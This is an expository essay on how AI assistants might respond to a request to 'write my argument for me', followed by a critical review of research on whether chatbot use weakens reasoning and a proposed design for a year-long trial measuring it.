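### "Write my argument for me"

Suppose a user named Marta learns that the council plans to close her local library. Residents can speak for three minutes at tonight's meeting. She tells her assistant about the plan and types "write my argument for me".

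If the assistant answers directly, it takes ten seconds to give Marta a speech about children's reading groups and pensioners who have no computer at home. If the meeting is in half an hour, this is the help she needs. But she runs into trouble when a councillor replies that the branch costs £90,000 a year and asks what she would cut instead. She told the assistant which side she is on, so it probably gave her many more reasons for her view than against it.

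An assistant that asks first might offer Marta a choice between a finished speech and help working out her own. She picks the finished speech, and the question has only delayed her by a few seconds. Her 16-year-old nephew sends the same request for a school assignment on the library and makes the same choice. Asking what they want respects them both but doesn't help either of them think. A question about the situation would help more. If the assistant asks Marta whether she will have to defend the argument in person, she realises that she will, which gives her a reason of her own to want more than a speech.

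An assistant that starts with questions asks for the user's main reason and what the council will say against it. This suits the nephew, if he answers. He may find that he can't answer the objection about cost, look up the library's budget, and end up with an argument he understands. But he may also type "just write it", and then the assistant has to give in or lose him to another assistant. For Marta, who has half an hour left, this approach is the worst of the three.

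The assistant could also write the speech first, then ask Marta the question the councillor is most likely to raise, so she can answer it on the way to the meeting. Marta loses nothing by this, and the assistant doesn't have to assume what is good for her. She may not bother to answer, though. The question would come too late for the nephew, because writing the argument was the exercise.

The nephew's school can do more for him than any assistant's default behavior. The physics lecturer concluded that "you may not use AI" is only a wish once students leave the classroom. Students in the lecturer's course may use AI to produce their work, but each must then defend it in a one-to-one conversation. If the nephew knew his teacher would ask him about the £90,000, he would have a reason to choose the assistant that asks him first.

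## Measuring whether a person reasons better

A teacher can find out in a few minutes what Marta's nephew can do without his assistant by asking him about the £90,000. It is harder for researchers to find out whether hundreds of people reason better after months with a chatbot than they would have without it. Many studies measure something easier, such as brain activity, people's opinions of their own thinking, or the quality of essays they wrote with help.

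### Brain recordings of essay writers

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, studied 54 students from universities around Boston, in three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could use Google without its AI answers, and the third had no online tools. Over several months, each student wrote three 20-minute essays on questions such as whether we should always think before we speak. Then 18 of the 54 wrote a fourth essay on a topic they had already covered, and the ChatGPT users and the unaided writers among them swapped conditions.

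The students wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which record the tiny voltage changes that brain activity produces at the scalp. The researchers calculated *connectivity*, or how strongly the signals at different points on the scalp are statistically linked. Connectivity was strongest in the unaided writers and weakest in the ChatGPT users, who also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes later. When ChatGPT users wrote the fourth essay alone, their connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked alone from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues call this effect "cognitive debt".

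None of these measures shows how well anyone reasoned. In *Scientific American*'s "Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?", Kosmyna said that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can mean deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. Copying and pasting could explain the quoting result. Chow reported in *TIME* that ChatGPT users were often doing this by the end, and people can't easily quote text they never wrote.

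Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the original researchers also asked participants about the arguments in their essays but did not report the answers. Those answers might have been better evidence of reasoning than the EEG data.

Stanković and colleagues calculate that the design needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. For the more usual 80% chance, it needed about 100, still nearly twice as many as the study had. Stanković and colleagues also could not tell how the researchers had corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests on the recordings. At the usual threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise would produce about 50 positive results.

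The fourth session is the only part of the study that bears on lasting harm, and it is the weakest part. The students were returning to an old topic, so familiarity could have changed their brain activity. No students returned to an old topic with the same tool as before, so the study can't show how much familiarity mattered. The paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in that session.

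*Your Brain on ChatGPT* reports in its abstract that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". On the project's website, the researchers rightly ask readers to treat the conclusions as preliminary. The study is decent evidence that people know less about text a chatbot wrote for them, but it doesn't show that their thinking got worse.

### Asking people about their own thinking

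Three surveys link AI use to weaker critical thinking. Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that heavier AI users tended to score lower on critical thinking, especially younger users, as summarised in the paper *PAUSE* (2026). Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers and found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking during their tasks. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities and found that those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand things and less critical thinking.

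Choudhuri and colleagues measured these habits by self-report, using questionnaires that other researchers had validated. A questionnaire can give consistent results without measuring the skill. A student who has just learned to question her assumptions may notice how often she fails to, and rate herself lower than a student who never questions hers. People don't always misjudge themselves, though. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much ChatGPT had changed their test scores, or would have changed them. Students who had used it gave estimates close to the measured effect, while the comparison group overestimated it.

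The second difficulty is *reverse causation*, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. Choudhuri and colleagues built a statistical model in which trust leads to routine use and routine use weakens thinking habits. The survey answers fit that model, but they would probably also fit one in which students who care little about understanding a subject hand more of it to AI. A student with a 25-hour job might also use AI more and reflect less because she is tired. Choudhuri and colleagues suspect a cycle in which use weakens the habits and weaker habits encourage use. A single survey can't separate these possibilities.

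In the same study, students who liked technology, took risks and felt confident with computers seemed more prone to disengage, and earlier experience with AI did not protect them. A trial that recruited only keen users might therefore overstate the harm to everyone else.

### The essay and the student

An experiment avoids reverse causation but can still measure the wrong outcome. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), a randomised trial with 117 students in four groups, ChatGPT raised essay scores by more than an experienced human expert did. The researchers doubted that this reflected real skill, and they detected no difference in knowledge or transfer. But with about 29 students in each group, they could easily have missed one.

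In the October 2026 version of Contractor and Reyes's paper, graders rated essays from students who could use ChatGPT 0.34 standard deviations higher than essays from the other students. An earlier version had found no reliable difference. Software also flagged much more of the ChatGPT group's text as AI-written. A week later, the same students wrote about a different question on the same subject without AI, and the ChatGPT group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher. Only this second difference measures what the students could do on their own.

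The reported percentages imply that only about seven students mostly let ChatGPT write for them, too few to support the popular finding that such students lose their gains.

Supervising a test matters as much as forbidding AI on it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students' scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised tests. A researcher with only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that students were learning more.

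### Later tests and unfamiliar topics

A test at the end of a session can overstate or understate lasting gains. The gains from Dialogic Teaching in England had mostly disappeared by the next year. But the benefits of effortful practice often appear later, so a Socratic chatbot could look no better than an ordinary one on the day and better three months later. Most trials of Socratic chatbots would have missed a delayed benefit because they ended with the conversation.

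Most of the school studies tested only near transfer. To find out whether students have also become harder to fool, researchers need to ask questions with right and wrong answers about material from another field, such as a health article that confuses correlation with cause. They should include sound articles too, because otherwise a student who has learned to object to everything would get full marks.

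### AI markers and missing students

Essays are expensive to mark, so some researchers, including Zhi and colleagues and the Bocconi team, have used language models to mark them. Fan reports that AI scoring of open-ended answers can be reliable enough with as few as fourteen questions per test. The main danger is that an AI marker may favour writing that sounds like a chatbot. Suppose it gives such essays an undeserved bonus of 0.2 standard deviations, and half of the students who practised with a chatbot have picked up its style. The average score of everyone who practised would rise by 0.1 standard deviations with no improvement in reasoning. The marker's scores could still agree closely with a teacher's, because the bonus is small compared with the differences between students.

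Using two human markers who don't know which group each essay came from is safer than relying on an AI. If there isn't enough money for them to mark every essay, an AI can mark the rest, provided the researchers check its scores against the humans' separately for each group.

Missing students can distort the results just as much, as they did in Liu and colleagues' first experiment. If two groups are equally good and the weakest tenth of one skips the final test, that group's average rises by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is as large as many of the effects researchers hope to find. Weak students might be especially likely to abandon a demanding chatbot.

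### The comparison group

Several trials, including those of MAIKE and the Taiwanese Python tutor, compared one chatbot with another. The results show which one a designer should build, but not whether a school should use either. Other trials compared AI with demanding alternatives. Contractor and Reyes list active learning in class, human tutors and note-taking, and warn that such results show AI's value relative to those alternatives, not its effect on learning overall. Both kinds of comparison are useful, but people often quote the results as if they measured the same thing.

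Study time matters too, as the conflict between Barcaui's results and those of Contractor and Reyes suggested. Researchers should let study time vary and record it if they want to know what happens in real life, but hold it fixed if they want to measure the value of dialogue.

### Averages of unlike studies

A *meta-analysis* pools the results of many studies into one average. Fan describes one that found a large average gain from ChatGPT, 0.7 standard deviations. Fan also describes one in mathematics education that found an average gain of 0.42 standard deviations, along with signs of substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

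Such averages can mix people's performance with AI and their performance afterwards. If five studies find that people do 0.9 better with the chatbot open, and five find that they do 0.1 worse after it is gone, the average is a gain of 0.4, which describes neither outcome. A commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour* that Fan cites calls mistaking assisted performance for learning an "AI-induced performance illusion".

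*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) separates productivity from learning in programming. Across ten studies of learning, the average effect was 0.14, with a margin of error from −0.18 to 0.47, so the true effect could be anything from modest harm to a sizeable benefit. Results varied widely, and the paper suggests that one reason may be whether students still had AI during the test. If so, the learning average includes some assisted performance.

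Pooling also can't rescue weak studies. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants.

### How many people a trial needs

The size of a trial depends on the smallest effect worth finding. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a reasonable target, since it is larger than the effects in the English school trials and about the size of the best-known losses and gains from AI. The rule of thumb that the planners of the 48-school trial used is a rounded version of a standard formula. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

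2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect size)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect size of 0.2, the formula gives 15.68 ÷ 0.04, or 392 people per group.

Assigning whole classes instead of individual students requires a much larger sample. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.1 and classes have 25 students, the sample has to be 1 + (24 × 0.1) = 3.4 times as large. Each group then needs 1,333 students, or about 54 classes, whereas Kuhn and Crowell had three classes in total.

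The table shows the smallest effect that each of several studies had an 80% chance of detecting, if we treat each person as giving one score and ignore any adjustment for earlier ability.

| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kosmyna and colleagues, ChatGPT and no tools | 18 and 18 | 0.93 |
| *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, any two conditions | about 29 and 29 | 0.74 |
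| MAIKE and the plainer tutor | 31 and 34 | 0.70 |
| Contractor and Reyes, with and without ChatGPT | about 105 and 105 | 0.39 |
| Target | 392 and 392 | 0.20 |

A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) found no significant differences in essay quality among 24 participants. Comparing two separate groups of 12 would reliably detect only effects larger than about 1.2 standard deviations.

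Small studies that find an effect also usually exaggerate it. If the true effect were 0.2, a study the size of MAIKE's would detect it only about one time in eight. To reach statistical significance, the measured effect would have to be at least about 0.5, two and a half times the true effect. This exaggeration helps explain why the effects of Philosophy for Children shrank as its trials grew.

### Instruments for tracking learning over months

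AI companies hold records of millions of conversations, but Fan argues that these records show what people produce with AI, not what they can do alone. Fan proposes linking consenting students' chat logs to their results on supervised tests of the same topics, including delayed tests and tests with new problems. This is still a plan, though Fan tried a rough version with existing data on 181 students. Their assignment scores were far higher than their supervised exam scores, but the assignments and exams differed in too many other ways to conclude much from the gap.

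Choudhuri and colleagues offer their questionnaire for wider use. Researchers could give it to the same people every few months to learn whether their reported habits change after they start using AI, but it would not show whether their reasoning changes. *PAUSE* supports self-reflection and does not test skill either.

### A trial that could answer the question

A decisive trial could recruit 16- and 17-year-olds and run for a school year, with two half-hour sessions a week. That is about 36 hours, close to the 43 that Kuhn and Crowell's students spent each year. All the students would argue about the same questions with the same evidence and write a short piece alone after every topic, so only their partners would differ.

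| Group | Practice | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing chatbot | Takes the opposing side in short messages, then swaps sides | The method under test |
| Ordinary assistant | Answers whatever the student asks | The AI most people already use |
| Classmate | Disagrees by text chat, with a new partner each time | The human alternative |
| No partner | The student writes both sides of the argument | Equal practice without AI |

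The researchers should name one main comparison in advance, between students who argue with the chatbot and students who work without a partner. This is the hardest fair test because both groups spend the same time thinking about both sides. A comparison with students who did nothing extra, as in Nigeria, would more easily show a benefit, but it would not establish whether the chatbot mattered.

Because every student works at a laptop, the researchers can assign students individually instead of by class. They need 392 students per group, so allowing for a fifth to drop out, they would enroll 490 per group, or 1,960 in all. Assigning whole classes would take 216 classes, or 5,400 students, before allowing for dropouts. But with individual assignment, classmates in different groups may swap tips, which would make the groups' results more alike than they should be.

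Students would take supervised tests without AI before the trial, a week after it and six months after it, always on topics they had not practised. The six-month result is the one that counts. There should be four tests:

- An essay on a new public question, for near transfer, with two human markers who don't know the student's group.
- A set of short articles about health, money and statistics, some sound and some with a planted flaw, for far transfer. The student says which is which and why.
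- A choice of reading. Before the essay, the student sees twenty headlines and may open six, and the researchers count how many oppose her view. Nobody prompts her to look at the other side.
- A measure of persistence. The student gets puzzles that take about ten minutes, earns money for each one she solves and can give up at any time.

Giving every student the same puzzles would mix persistence with ability, as Liu and colleagues' measure did. The researchers could instead use each student's first test to choose puzzles that the student has about a one-in-three chance of solving, then compare how long students keep trying.

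Students in every group will use AI at home, so the trial would measure what the sessions add to ordinary AI use in 2026. The researchers should record home use, with consent, and keep the records away from teachers, as Fan recommends. They should also keep the same version of the chatbot all year, so that students tested in June have practised with the one they started with in September.

If the chatbot group did as well as the group that argued with classmates, with a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, a school could choose between the two on cost and enjoyment, knowing that a large difference was unlikely. If the chatbot group did only as well as the group that had no partner, working alone on paper would be as effective, at least for a year's practice. The harder skills took Kuhn and Crowell's students years to learn, so the trial should run for a second year if possible. The Education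 Endowment Foundation has already paid for a two-year trial in 198 schools, so this length and size are feasible.
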